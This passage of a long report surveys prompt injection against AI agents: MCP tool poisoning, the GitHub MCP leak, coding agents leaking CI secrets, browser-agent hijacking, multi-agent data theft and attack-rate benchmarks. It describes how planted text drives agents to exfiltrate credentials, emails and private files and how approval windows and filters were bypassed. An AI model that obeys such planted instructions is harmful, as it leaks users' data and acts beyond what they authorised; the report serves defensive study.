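After each repair, the search for another way to send data out began again. Salesforce introduced its address control in September 2025 and had to fix a bypass less than a year later. The entry points are harder to close, because a company cannot stop accepting email from customers or enquiries from prospective ones. A vendor can instead keep outside text away from private data during a task, as Microsoft has tried to do with its layered defences and its research system FIDES.

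These attacks would also have been hard for customers to notice. In EchoLeak and SearchLeak, the employee's browser contacted only Microsoft services, which most companies that use Copilot have to allow. In SalesBleed, the harmful instruction was in an ordinary sales lead. Customers could still limit how much data an attack exposed by restricting what the assistant could read. The Next Web recommends this for Copilot, because future attacks of this kind can't reach files that Copilot hasn't indexed.

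### The Salesloft Drift breach

EchoLeak, SearchLeak and SalesBleed are known from researchers' demonstrations. In August 2025, however, intruders used stolen access tokens to steal large amounts of real company data through an AI product. The published investigations do not describe any manipulation of the product's model.

The product was Drift, a sales chatbot that the software company Salesloft had acquired in 2024. The Record explains that customers typically connected Drift to other systems, including Salesforce, to track their dealings with buyers. Drift held an access token for each connection.

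The intrusion began months before the thefts. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft*, intruders had access to Salesloft's GitHub account between March and June 2025, downloaded material from several code repositories and added a guest user. They also explored the Salesloft and Drift systems, and later entered Drift's environment on Amazon's cloud platform and took the tokens for customers' connections.

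Google's report *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) dates the main campaign from 8 August to at least 18 August. The intruders used the tokens to query customers' Salesforce databases and export information from accounts, sales opportunities, user records and support cases. One query was for employees' names, email addresses, telephone numbers and job titles.

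The intruders then searched the exported data for credentials to other systems, such as passwords, keys to Amazon's cloud platform and tokens for the data service Snowflake. Larsen and colleagues believe that finding these credentials was the intruders' main aim. A support case can contain a password that a customer sent to a technician, so stolen sales and support data could lead to intrusions elsewhere.

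Larsen told CyberScoop that Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. By early September, The Hacker News (2025) had counted 22 companies that confirmed an impact. That count includes only companies that had come forward, and some of the 700 may have lost nothing, so the number that had data stolen is probably somewhere in between.

An intruder with a token could take data in bulk. One query in Google's report could return up to 10,000 support cases, whereas Varonis's demonstration sent out one email subject line in a web address. The intruders also did not have to wait for an employee to ask a question.

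On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active tokens for the Salesforce connection, and Salesforce removed Drift from its app marketplace. Larsen and colleagues found no flaw in Salesforce's core platform, which had accepted valid tokens as designed. The intruders deleted their query jobs, but Salesforce's logs survived, so customers could still look for unusual activity by the account Drift used.

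At first, Salesloft said that customers without a Salesforce connection were safe. On 28 August, Google reported that the intruders had also taken tokens for Drift's email connection and used them on 9 August to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google advised customers to treat every token stored in Drift as potentially compromised. The email tokens gave access only to accounts that someone had specifically connected to Drift, so the intruders could not use them to read a company's other mail.

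CyberScoop noted that when Salesloft published its findings on the breach in September, the company did not say how the intruders had entered its GitHub account or Drift's cloud environment, or why it kept the tokens there. Other vendors would need those details to judge whether they had made the same mistake.

A similar breach followed in June 2026 at Klue, whose software gathers information about its customers' competitors. *Klue Confirms Breach Exposed CRM Data Across Integrations* (Millward, 2026) reports that Klue identified unauthorised activity on 12 June. The intruder had used Klue's connections to reach customers' data in Salesforce and other sales platforms. The affected customers included the security companies Huntress and Tanium.

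## Tool servers, coding agents and browser agents, 2024 to 2026

Drift and Klue each connected one vendor's product to its customers' systems. With the Model Context Protocol (MCP), users can make such connections themselves and give a single agent tools from several unrelated suppliers. Coding agents, browser agents and personal agents combine tools in similar ways, and many of them can also run commands or act through accounts the user is already logged in to.

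### How one MCP tool can influence another

When an application connects to an MCP server, the server sends it a list of tools with a description of each. The application puts the descriptions from every connected server into the model's input, and the model uses them to decide which tool to call. A description can also affect how the model uses other tools. For example, a sentence in a weather tool's description can change how the model uses an email tool, even though the weather tool's supplier has no access to the user's mail.

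Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* demonstrated the problem in April 2025 and named it tool poisoning. The researchers wrote a server with a tool for adding two numbers and connected it to Cursor, a coding agent. The tool's description included hidden instructions to read certain files and pass on their contents. Cursor sent the server a private login key and a configuration file of the kind that often holds credentials for a user's other MCP servers.

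Cursor asked for approval before it called the tool, but its approval window shortened the tool's inputs. The key did not appear even in the expanded view, so a user who read the window carefully would have thought they were approving an addition.

In another test, Invariant Labs connected Cursor to a trusted server that sent email and to a malicious server. The malicious server's description made a false claim about how the email tool worked, and Cursor then sent every message to the researchers, even when the user had named a different recipient. The agent never had to call the malicious tool, so a log would have listed only the trusted email tool, and only the recipient's address would have looked wrong.

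A supplier can also change a tool's description after the user has approved it, which researchers call a "rug pull". Microsoft's *Protecting against indirect prompt injection attacks in MCP* (2025) warns that this is a particular danger with hosted servers, whose operators can change descriptions at any time.

In June 2026, Microsoft (2026) described how such a change could affect a finance team. The team adds an outside server that checks suppliers' bank details, and the person in charge of the service approves it without a separate security review. A later update keeps the tool's name and summary but adds instructions to its description, so the agent starts attaching a summary of 30 unpaid invoices to its requests. An analyst who asks about a supplier still gets a normal answer. The agent has used only the analyst's permissions and contacted only an approved server, so an alarm may never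 go off.

Microsoft reports that attackers used techniques like these against enterprise agents in 2026, but does not name any affected organisation or say how many there were.

Invariant Labs recommends that applications pin each tool. The application stores a checksum, a short value calculated from the approved description, and refuses to use the tool if the description no longer matches. Pinning would have exposed the change in Microsoft's example. It does not help if the description was malicious from the start, or if a legitimate tool returns text from an untrusted source.

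### The GitHub MCP disclosure

GitHub's official MCP server was open to attack even though its tools were not malicious. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes a May 2025 test on an account with one public project, a simple game, and several private ones. The researchers filed a report on the public project, as anyone on GitHub could, and put instructions for an agent in it. They then asked Claude Desktop, running Claude 4 Opus, to look at the project's open reports.

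The agent collected information from the private projects and published it in a proposed change to the public one. The information included the names of private projects, the account holder's salary and their plan to move to South America.

Invariant Labs concluded that GitHub could not fix the problem by patching the server, because the harm came from an agent handling public text and private data in the same session. It suggested limiting an agent to one repository (a store of a project's code and history) per session. That would have prevented this leak but would also rule out any task that needs two repositories.

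Claude Desktop asks for approval of each tool call by default, so an attentive user could have stopped the attack. According to Invariant Labs, many users choose "Always Allow" instead. DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* attributes this to confirmation fatigue, since busy agents make many calls and approval protects users only if they check every detail. The MCP specification recommends human approval, but most of the applications Majeed and colleagues surveyed lack an approval step.

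At the time, a contributor had proposed a filter that would show the agent only text from people with permission to change the project's code. DevClass called the idea "interesting but crude", because it would also hide many useful reports. GitHub (2025) adopted a version of it that December as Lockdown mode, which users have to turn on. GitHub also began removing invisible characters and other hidden text by default.

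Removing hidden text helps against instructions that a human reviewer could not have seen. Instructions in visible text still reach the model unless the user has turned on Lockdown mode.

### Coding agents that read strangers' reports

Many projects run coding agents on GitHub Actions, a service that starts automated jobs when, for example, someone files a report or proposes a change. These jobs often have access to secrets, such as the keys for a paid AI service or the token for publishing a release. A coding agent running in such a job may read a stranger's text in an environment that holds those secrets and lets it run commands.

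In April 2026, the security engineer Aonan Guan and researchers at Johns Hopkins University showed that planted text could make three vendors' agents reveal credentials. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* reports the bounties and fixes.

| Agent | What the attack exposed | Bounty | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review | Anthropic's service key, GitHub tokens and other secrets in the job | $100 | Rated it critical, blocked one command and added a warning to the documentation |
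| Google's Gemini CLI Action | The Gemini service key | $1,337 | Added protective instructions to the model's standing prompt |
| GitHub Copilot Agent | Credentials in the agent's environment | $500 | Classed it as a known architectural limitation |

The attacks on Anthropic's and Google's agents required no action from the project's owners, because the jobs started automatically. With Copilot, someone on the project had to assign the report to the agent. That person would not have seen the planted text, which was in a part of the report that GitHub does not display.

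Lyons (2026), in *Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds*, explains that GitHub had added three safeguards around Copilot beyond those in the model and its prompt. They filtered secrets out of the agent's environment, scanned for leaked secrets and restricted network access. Guan got past all three. A firewall does little against this method because the stolen data leaves through GitHub itself, for example in comments the attacker can read.

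Guan considers the repairs narrow. Google gave its agent new instructions but left it with the same tools, and Anthropic blocked a single command instead of limiting the reviewing agent to the tools it needed. Guan believes the attack on Anthropic's agent would still work with different wording but did not attempt a full bypass after the repair.

The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* reports that none of the three companies assigned a CVE or published an advisory. Many projects keep using the same version of an automated tool until someone updates it, and security scanners rely on CVEs to identify versions with known flaws. Guan told Lyons that some users were certainly still on vulnerable versions.

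Anthropic warns in its documentation that its review tool is "not hardened against prompt injection attacks" and should review only trusted changes. Developers may read this when they set up the tool, but those who installed it months earlier have little reason to look again.

The Next Web attributes the silence partly to the lack of an agreed way for vendors to disclose flaws that come partly from a model's behaviour. The ordinary CVE system can still handle some of these flaws. Anthropic assigned CVE-2026-54316 to a flaw in its coding agent Claude Code after the security company Novee reported problems there. According to Vulners' *CVE-2026-54316 Claude Code*, the agent's fetch tool had approved all of huggingface.co in advance, where anyone can publish, so Claude Code could contact attacker-controlled pages without asking the user. Tenable had found a similar weakness in ChatGPT's trust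 in Bing links.

Underhill (2026) reports in *Black Hat 2026* that researchers at Novee found critical flaws in the repositories of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, where each company was running its own coding agent with default settings. Novee presented the research at the Black Hat conference in August 2026. One report from a stranger was enough to make Claude Code run commands and expose credentials. Google rated its flaw 10, the maximum severity score, and changed what Gemini CLI trusts when it runs without a person present.

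In OpenAI's repository, the coding agent Codex could write to a file of standing instructions that later stages of the same job read, so text planted in the first stage could influence the others. OpenAI separated the stages, and its documentation now describes the file as untrusted.

Two months earlier, Microsoft (2026) had reported that Anthropic's Claude Code GitHub Action could expose a job's secrets while processing untrusted content. These reports suggest that vendors were still fixing individual cases of the problem Guan had described, in which an agent reads untrusted content while it has access to secrets it does not need.

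### The Cline release

In February 2026, an attacker used a token exposed by such a flaw to tamper with Cline, a widely used coding agent. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) traces the problem to an automated helper the company had added in December to sort incoming GitHub reports. The helper used Claude, read reports from any GitHub user and could run commands.

The helper had permission to read the code and edit reports but not to change the code or publish anything. However, its job shared a cache, a store of temporary files, with the nightly job that prepared new releases and had the publishing credentials. Someone who took control of the helper could use the cache to interfere with the nightly job. A review of the helper's own permissions would have missed this connection.

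The security researcher Adnan Khan reported the flaw on 1 January, and Cline did not act on it until Khan published the details on 9 February. Cline removed the helper within half an hour and began replacing its credentials, but it deleted the wrong token and left the exposed one active. On 17 February, an unknown party used that token to publish an altered version of Cline's command-line program.

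The altered version installed OpenClaw, the open-source personal agent, on users' computers without their consent. That version remained available for about eight hours, and *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) reports roughly 4,000 downloads. Cline found no malicious code in the release and no theft of user data.

Cline confirms that the attacker used the exposed token, but it describes the route through the helper only as possible and includes no record of the theft. *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* attributes the theft to an instruction in the title of a GitHub issue. In either case, the token would have been useless if Cline had revoked it on 9 February.

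Cline has since removed the AI helper and stopped using long-lived publishing tokens. Its releases now include a cryptographic record of the source code and the job that produced them. Staff must also test that an old credential no longer works, because the management page they relied on in February did not list the exposed token.

Attackers can also put malware in code that developers have good reason to trust. 404 Media's *Microsoft Hacked to Deliver Malware to Claude and Gemini Users* reports that Microsoft shut down more than 70 of its GitHub repositories after hackers planted malware in them. According to researchers, the malware would steal credentials when a developer opened the code in a tool such as Claude Code or Gemini CLI. An allowlist that accepted everything from Microsoft would have let this code through.

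### Browser agents and the accounts they inherit

An agent working in a person's browser sends the cookies that keep the person logged in to websites, so it can open their mail without knowing the password. The mail service cannot easily distinguish the agent's requests from the person's.

Browsers normally prevent a page on one site from reading what the user has open on another. A browser agent weakens this separation because it can read a public page, open the user's mailbox in another tab and copy text from it into the public page. ThaiCERT's *Chrome Extension "Claude" Poses Security Risks as Hackers Could Abuse AI* (2026) summarises a warning from Zenity's researchers about Anthropic's browser extension. The extension works in the user's logged-in browser, so it has continuing access to services such as Google Drive, Slack and a company's internal tools.

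In August 2025, Brave, which makes a rival browser, reported that Perplexity's browser, Comet, gave its model the text of a web page without separating it from the user's request. Brave's researchers hid instructions in a Reddit comment and asked Comet to summarise the page. Comet found the user's email address, read a one-time login code in their Gmail account and posted both as a reply on Reddit.

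Perplexity made a first fix within days of receiving the report in July, but Brave found it incomplete. Brave published its findings after a later fix seemed to work, then added that further tests showed the problem was still not fully solved.

Other browser extensions can also misuse an agent. Hackread's *ClaudeBleed Vulnerability Lets Hackers Hijack Claude Chrome Extension to Steal Data* describes a flaw that the security company LayerX found in Claude for Chrome. The flaw let another extension, even one with no special permissions, direct Claude to steal private files and send emails. Anthropic responded in May 2026 by limiting such requests to a fixed set of tasks, according to The Hacker News (2026).

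In July, the company Manifold Security reported that another browser extension could still start Claude for Chrome's nine built-in tasks. Claude for Chrome waits for a click before it runs one of these tasks, but does not check whether a person made the click (Constantin, *AI agent security*, 2026). The other extension can imitate a click and make Claude read the user's Gmail, Google Docs or calendar. According to The Hacker News, that extension needs access to claude.ai, which many extensions do not have.

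By default, the user still sees a window asking them to approve the task. If they have switched on "Act without asking" mode, the task runs without an approval request. Manifold rates the flaw high severity in the default mode and critical in the other.

Anthropic's earlier fix had changed the tasks that another program could request without restricting which programs could make requests. According to Malwarebytes' *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail*, Anthropic acknowledged Manifold's two reports a day after receiving them and then closed both as resolved. IT-Branschen reports that Anthropic said it had already recorded the false clicks as part of a larger security effort. Anthropic classified the other finding, a setting that skips permission prompts, as merely informative. Manifold agreed that an attacker would need another flaw to exploit that setting.

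TechRadar's *'The bypass is still six lines of JavaScript'* (2026) reports that the vulnerable code had not changed over eight updates. The Hacker News examined version 1.0.80 and confirmed that both weaknesses remained, with no patch available on 14 July. An attacker must first get an extension onto the user's browser, which is harder than planting text on a web page. However, the attack does not depend on deceiving the model about who wrote a text, so training the model to recognise planted instructions would not prevent it.

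### OpenClaw

OpenClaw has the reach of both a coding agent and a browser agent, and it can also have access to its user's messaging accounts. If manipulated, it may have access to its owner's work, bank and private correspondence together, whereas a workplace assistant is generally limited to the data in one employer's systems.

Besides the leaks through link previews and the requests to private network addresses, OpenClaw had a flaw, CVE-2026-25253, in the page from which users control the agent. The page accepted a server address from a link and sent that server the user's access token without asking, so an attacker could take control of the agent by getting the user to open a malicious link. OpenClaw fixed this in version 2026.1.29.

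Users can extend OpenClaw with skills, which are packages of instructions and sometimes code that prepare an agent for a particular job. Many come from a public marketplace called ClawHub. The Next Web cites an audit of nearly 4,000 ClawHub skills that found at least one security flaw in more than a third and critical problems in 13.4%. The figures do not separate malicious authors from careless ones, but the difference may not matter much to users, since a carelessly written skill can also expose a password or run a stranger's command.

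After the Cline incident, Cline called OpenClaw a legitimate project whose unwanted installation "does not pose a security risk", while *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* describes it as an agent with full system access, installed without consent. A new copy of OpenClaw has no accounts or model connected to it, so the immediate danger was probably small. But people who did not know they had it would not have updated it or checked its settings, and its safety depends heavily on both.

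### How connected agents pass influence on

A company may try to limit the damage by dividing work among several agents, each with only a few permissions. *OMNI-LEAK* (Naik, Culligan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether planted text could still move private data through such a system.

In the experiments, an agent called the orchestrator received the user's request and divided it among specialised agents. One agent turned questions into database queries, and another sent emails. The database had a public table of employees and a private table that included their Social Security numbers. If the user had no right to see the private table, the database agent could not read it or detect that it existed. An outsider therefore could not obtain the numbers just by persuading the agents.

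The researchers planted instructions in a text field of the public table. When a user with access to both tables asked an ordinary question, such as which department a colleague worked in, the database agent could read the planted text. In a successful attack, the agent fetched the private numbers and returned them to the orchestrator with a request to send them out. The orchestrator then had the email agent send them to the attacker.

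The database agent could not send email and the email agent could not access the database, so someone assessing either one separately would have found no route for a leak. The access control also worked as designed, because the database agent fetched the numbers for a user who was entitled to see them.

Naik and colleagues wrote ten planted texts, each in two versions, one that used knowledge of the database's layout and one that did not. They tested every combination of these with five ordinary questions and three database sizes ten times, for a total of 10 × 2 × 5 × 3 × 10 = 3,000 runs per model. They counted a run as successful only if the correct numbers reached the correct email address.

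The table gives the number of requests needed, on average, for one successful theft. The ranges cover the three database sizes.

| Model used for all agents | Attacker knows the layout | Attacker does not know the layout |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 4 to 6 | 7 to 9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9 to 17 | 14 to 20 |
| GPT-4.1 | 17 to 23 | 34 to 56 |
| o4-mini | 500 with the smallest database, no success with the others | No success |
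| Claude Sonnet 4 | No success | No success |

Naik and colleagues conclude that hiding the layout adds little protection. Their results support this for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but with GPT-4.1 an attacker who didn't know the layout needed about twice as many requests or more. They also found no consistent effect of database size and suggest that large commercial databases may be at risk too. Their largest tables had only 100 rows, so the experiments give limited support for this.

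A cautious orchestrator may not protect a system whose other agents are easier to manipulate. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the orchestrator and GPT-4.1 mini in the other roles, a theft took only 6 to 16 requests on average. GPT-4.1 mini had paraphrased the planted instruction, and Claude could no longer recognise it as suspicious. With the models swapped, the attack failed completely in four of six test conditions and needed 84 and 250 requests in the other two.

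However, an attack sometimes worked against Claude Sonnet 4 in a setup without an email agent. The planted text contained an instruction to copy the private data into the public table, and it succeeded once in 78 to 500 requests. Naik and colleagues suspect that the model had been trained to treat unfamiliar email addresses as suspicious, but not copying within the same database.

Even a low leak rate can matter when many people use a system. If each request has a 1 in 500 chance of causing a leak, the chance of at least one leak in *n* requests is 1 − (1 − 1/500)^*n*, or about 63% after 500 requests. Naik and colleagues estimate that a company of 100 people could make 500 requests in five days, assuming one request per person per day. Reaching a 63% chance would take longer if most requests never touched the planted record or came from employees without access to the private table.

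All five models date from 2025, and their makers have since released stronger ones, so the rates may not apply to current systems. However, the route does not depend on a particular model. Naik and colleagues recommend filtering messages between agents as well as messages from users, and alerting a person to suspicious activity.

### Whether users have accepted the risk

Vendors sometimes decline to fix a flaw, arguing that the user chose to install a powerful tool. Anthropic took this position in February 2026 over its Claude Desktop Extensions, MCP servers that a user can install with one click. LayerX's *Claude Desktop Extensions Exposes Over 10,000 Users to Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* points out that the extensions run outside any sandbox with full privileges on the computer.

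LayerX's researchers gave Claude a connection to Google Calendar and an extension that could run commands. They created a calendar event with plainly worded instructions to download code and run it. When they asked Claude to check the latest events and "take care of it", Claude ran the code. LayerX reported that the flaw affected 50 extensions and more than 10,000 users, and gave it the maximum severity score of 10. It called the attack "zero-click", although the user still had to make that vague request.

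Anthropic told LayerX that the flaw was outside its threat model, the set of attacks that a product's designers try to prevent. Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions, Anthropic Declines Fix* quotes a spokesperson as saying that the user must have intentionally installed the tools and allowed them to run without prompts. Anthropic advises using the same care with MCP servers as with any other third-party software.

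There is a reasonable case for this view. Anthropic describes the feature as a tool for local development, and a developer who installs a program for running commands presumably wants Claude to run them. A developer who has also turned off the prompts has removed a protection that would probably have stopped the attack. If Anthropic blocked every combination of tools that could cause harm, it would also block much of the work people install them to do. LayerX's Roy Paz acknowledges that these assistants need deep access to be useful.

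The comparison with third-party software is imperfect, however, because people who install an ordinary program decide whether to trust its publisher. In LayerX's test, the publishers of both tools could have been honest, since the harmful instruction came from whoever wrote a calendar event. A user who approves a calendar tool and a command tool separately may not realize that a stranger's invitation could lead to a command. LayerX argues that calendar data should not reach a command tool unless the user has knowingly agreed to it at least once.

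Approval also means less when users cannot see what they are approving, as with Cursor's shortened window, or when a supplier later changes the tool. In a company, the employee who clicks "allow" may be accepting a risk to customers or colleagues who had no say.

Nobody, including Anthropic, disputed the facts in LayerX's report, according to CSO Online's *Anthropic's DXT poses "critical RCE vulnerability" by running with full system privileges* (2026). The disagreement was over whether vendors should ship products with restrictive settings or leave companies' security chiefs to adjust the settings. Paz wants a "shared responsibility" model that states who must secure each part of an AI tool.

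Under such a model, users could fairly be held responsible for the tools they install and the accounts they connect. But only the vendor can make the approval window show the full action, require new approval when a description changes, or stop calendar text from starting a command without notifying the user. A user who has switched off prompts for routine work has not clearly agreed to give up those protections.

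## How often attacks are found and how often they succeed

Published figures on attacks against AI agents measure three different things. Web scans count planted instructions on public pages, including pages that no agent will ever read. Tests measure how often a model follows instructions planted by researchers. Incident reports show whether an organisation suffered harm. A high figure for one doesn't imply a high figure for the others.

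### Planted instructions on the public web

In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses for planted instructions. Most of their data came from an October 2025 snapshot by Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and they added results from two services that scan internet servers. They looked for 3,963 telltale phrases, such as commands to ignore earlier instructions. Such phrases also appear in tutorials and news articles, so the researchers reviewed the 31,206 matches and found that 15,387 were genuine instructions to an AI system.

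Planted instructions of this kind are rare on the open web. Common Crawl accounted for 12,075 of them, on 9,676 pages, or about eight per million pages. Fifty-four templates make up 95% of the total.

Site operators had placed 78% of the instances themselves, and many had a defensive purpose. In 4,093 instances, the text instructed AI systems not to reuse personal information or copyrighted work. In 3,096, it was meant to expose automated visitors, for example by instructing any AI that filled in a form to include a particular word. An instance could have several purposes.

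The largest group, 8,894 instances, was meant to disrupt AI systems, mostly by making them produce nonsense. Khodayari and colleagues class this group as offensive, but much of it targets programs that copy websites' content, so some website operators may regard it as self-defence. Only 13 instances were meant to extract confidential information.

In April 2026, Google published a scan comparing several monthly snapshots of the same archive. Its researchers searched for known phrases, used the company's Gemini model to classify the matches and then checked the results by hand. Malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google did not publish the underlying counts, so the increase could be a few dozen cases or a few thousand.

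Most of the attacks Google found were crude. A few tried to steal data or delete files, but their writers often seemed to be experimenting or playing pranks. Google saw no significant use of the data theft methods security researchers published in 2025. Other planted text promoted a business in AI search results or lured agents to a page that never finished loading.

### What the scans miss

Both scans started by searching for known phrases, so they would miss an attack written in ordinary language. The EchoLeak email, for example, addressed its human recipient and never mentioned an AI. Khodayari and colleagues think they also missed text in other languages and instructions inside images, and they call their count a lower bound.

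A website can also show planted text only to AI agents, as the site for an invented coffee shop did in the attack that leaked Claude's memories. An archive's ordinary crawler would record a harmless page. Common Crawl also leaves out most social media and pages that require a login. No web scan can reach emails, calendar invitations or sales forms, which carried the planted text in ShadowLeak, LayerX's calendar test and SalesBleed.

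Security companies can look for attacks in data from their own products instead. Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents* (March 2026) describes a scam page for "military glasses" with hidden instructions for an AI advertising reviewer to approve it. Unit 42 also found pages that tried to trigger payments or destroy data. This method can find pages that an archive misses, but it depends on what the company's customers encounter. Unit 42 also sells protection against these attacks.

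Unit 42 graded the attacks by what their writers intended, partly because it had little information about which ones worked. It knew of no confirmed case of such an attack fooling an advertising reviewer in actual use.

### Criminal tools and confirmed harm

Later reports suggest that criminals are becoming more interested in such attacks. In July 2026, Mascellino reported in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* that the security company Zscaler had found websites with hidden text meant to manipulate AI agents into making cryptocurrency payments.

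Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground* describes tools sold on closed criminal forums, with subscriptions from about $150 a month. They generate emails, PDF files, calendar invitations and web pages that contain hidden instructions for an AI agent. The calendar invitations are a particular concern because some calendars add them before the recipient accepts, and an agent may then read them when summarising the day.

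The tool may not work as advertised. Proofpoint, which sells email security, calls the methods experimental and doubts that an agent would act on the text in one of the sample PDFs, given where the tool had put it. Proofpoint also says that most reporting on prompt injection still comes from research rather than observed attacks, because deceiving people still works well and criminals have little reason to change their methods.

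Confirmed harm to organisations is harder to find. The intruders in the Drift breach stole customer data, but they used stolen tokens rather than planted text. Cline's altered release reached thousands of computers, but Cline says only that the attack may have come through its AI helper. Microsoft reported attacks on enterprise agents in 2026 but didn't name a victim.

Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, says IBM put the average cost of a breach caused by prompt injection at $5.89 million. That average doesn't show how many such breaches occurred or how anyone determined that prompt injection caused them.

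Few successful attacks have been confirmed, but that is only weak evidence that they are rare. A manipulated agent uses a normal account and normal tools, so the victim may never notice. However, the attacks found on the web are crude and prices on criminal forums are low, as one would expect if few criminals had yet made much money from such attacks.

### Tests with real web pages and company files

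An attack success rate is the share of test attacks that achieve their stated goal. The rate depends on the attacks, the task and the safeguards as well as the model, so figures from different tests are not directly comparable.

Khodayari and colleagues tested whether models would follow the planted instructions they had found. They chose 100 different instructions, prepared the page containing each one in four formats and asked 13 models to summarise it, for a total of 5,200 trials. The models followed the planted instruction in 81 trials, or about 1.6%. The rate was 4.2% for small models and 0.6% for closed models.

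The attacks' success also depended on the format of the page. Models followed the planted instructions 3.9% of the time when they received only a page's plain text, and 1.1% when they received its HTML, which can reveal that a passage is hidden. The rate fell to 0.2% when they received the complete server response, but about a quarter of those complete-response trials ended in an error, mostly because the input was too long for the model, so the low rate partly reflects failure to do the task. In six trials, a model recognised the planted instruction and still followed it.

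These trials used real published text, but the models only wrote summaries, so the results don't show whether an agent with tools would have taken a harmful action.

In *Exploiting Web Search Tools of AI Agents for Data Exfiltration*, a study partly from the University of Augsburg, Rall, Bauer and colleagues (2025) tested agents that had web search and access to a company's internal files. They stored a fictional project's secret in the files and directed the agents to a web page with hidden instructions. They counted an attack as successful if the secret reached their server. The agents had no defences beyond those built into the model.

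Help Net Security's *AI agents can leak company data through simple web searches* reports 1,068 attack attempts on each model. Grok 4 leaked the secret in 72.4% of them, while GPT-5 nano and OpenAI's larger open model, gpt-oss-120b, never did. Model size did not reliably predict how often a model leaked, since a version of Qwen3 with 235 billion parameters leaked in 28.3% of attempts and one with about 33 billion leaked in 8.2%. Rall and colleagues tried each variant of the attack only once and expect that repeated attempts would succeed more often.

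### FrontierBreach

The most recent comparison, PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, covers models released up to November 2026. It takes realistic office tasks from the GDPval set, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy, and adds attacks based on ones the company has studied. The attacks are designed to cause serious consequences, such as data exfiltration or ransomware.

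| Model | Developer | Attack success rate | Margin of error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | 2.4% | ±2.2 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 4.3% | ±2.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 7.6% | ±3.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 10.0% | ±4.2 |
| Muse Wonder | Meta | 15.2% | ±5.1 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | 31.4% | ±6.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 33.3% | ±6.7 |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 33.3% | ±6.7 |
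| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | 50.0% | ±7.1 |
| Grok 4.5 | xAI | 91.4% | ±4.0 |

The 21 models in the original comparison, which did not include Gemini 4 Carbon, averaged 34.9%. The order of the leading models is uncertain because their margins of error overlap, but the gap between them and Grok 4.5 is far too large to be due to chance.

PromptArmor sells AI security services, so it benefits when companies worry about these attacks. It also promotes FrontierBreach as having the leading attack success rates against every provider's models. A benchmark designed to find successful attacks can show that a model is vulnerable, but its success rates will probably be higher than those of the crude attacks usually found on web pages.

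PromptArmor labels the results "k=5", meaning five runs. Each run appears to count separately, rather than one success in five counting as a success. Every percentage on the leaderboard matches a whole number out of 210, which fits 42 cases run five times each. If one success in five were enough for each of 42 cases, the rates could move only in steps of about 2.4 points, and Gemini 4 Argon could not have scored 4.3%.

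The figures could also mean that there were 210 cases, each counted as a success if at least one of five runs succeeded. Gemini 4 Carbon's success rate per run would then be about 0.5%. The first reading is simpler, but which one is correct greatly affects any estimate of how often repeated attacks succeed.

### What developers publish

Developers also test their own models. According to Cross, OpenAI reported on 7 October 2026 that GPT-6 Sol resisted 97.13% of indirect prompt injections and 99.99% of direct ones, in which the user types the hostile instruction. The model failed to resist about one indirect attack in 35, compared with one direct attack in 10,000. The indirect result is more relevant to an agent that reads strangers' text.

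That failure rate of 2.87% is not directly comparable with GPT-6 Astra's 7.6% in FrontierBreach, because the models and the attacks were different. OpenAI has a commercial interest in a low rate, and PromptArmor has one in a high rate.

Developers' reports are also hard to compare with each other. VentureBeat examined what four companies had published by spring 2026, and a customer could not have ranked their models from those figures. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.8 covered tool use, coding, computer use and browsing, and showed how attack success rates changed over up to 100 or 200 attempts. OpenAI's report on GPT-5.5 gave a single score for known attacks through connectors. Google had published no prompt injection results for its Gemini 3 models, and Meta pointed to a public benchmark of 97 agent tasks.

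### How wording changes the result

In *The Framing Gap*, Rahman and Kim (2026) show how misleading a score of zero can be. They gave an agent a fake secret, told it to keep the secret from outsiders and asked it to summarise a web page that contained planted instructions. The agent's tools only recorded what it tried to do, so no real data could leak.

In one study, OpenAI's GPT-4o resisted ten types of openly worded attack every time. When the researchers presented the same leak as a routine technical step, the model failed 100% of the time with the most effective wordings. Five of the six models they tested had the same weakness.

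Removing the instruction to protect the secret made little difference, apparently because the model did not detect that the reworded request would leak it. GPT-4o failed in 31.9% of the reworded attacks with the instruction and 38.1% without it, a difference within the normal variation between runs.

The researchers then tried several defences that rely on a model's training, its instructions or a check of what it sends:

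| Defence | Attacks that still succeeded |
|---|---|
| A broad ban on revealing the secret in any form | 0% |
| A list of specific forbidden behaviours without the broad ban | 48.8% |
| SecAlign, which trains a model to resist prompt injection | 32.5% |
| Separate labelling of instructions and outside text | 38.8% |
| A filter on outgoing messages, tested with an encoding it did not know | 100% |

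The broad ban worked completely, but its success depended on one phrase. A separate detector that checked pages for injections also caught every reworded attack, with no false alarms. An attacker who knew about such a detector could look for wording that got past it, as the EchoLeak researchers did with Microsoft's classifier. Restricting where the agent could send data, or keeping the secret from the component that read the page, stopped every attack without relying on a model to recognise them.

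Rahman and Kim tested older and mostly small models, so their rates are weak evidence about models released in late 2026. The consumer version of ChatGPT leaked nothing in 48 valid trials, and the researchers could not determine why it did better than GPT-4o did on its own. They also wrote 13 entirely new attacks, none of which worked in 130 trials, but attacks that had already worked were easy to adapt.

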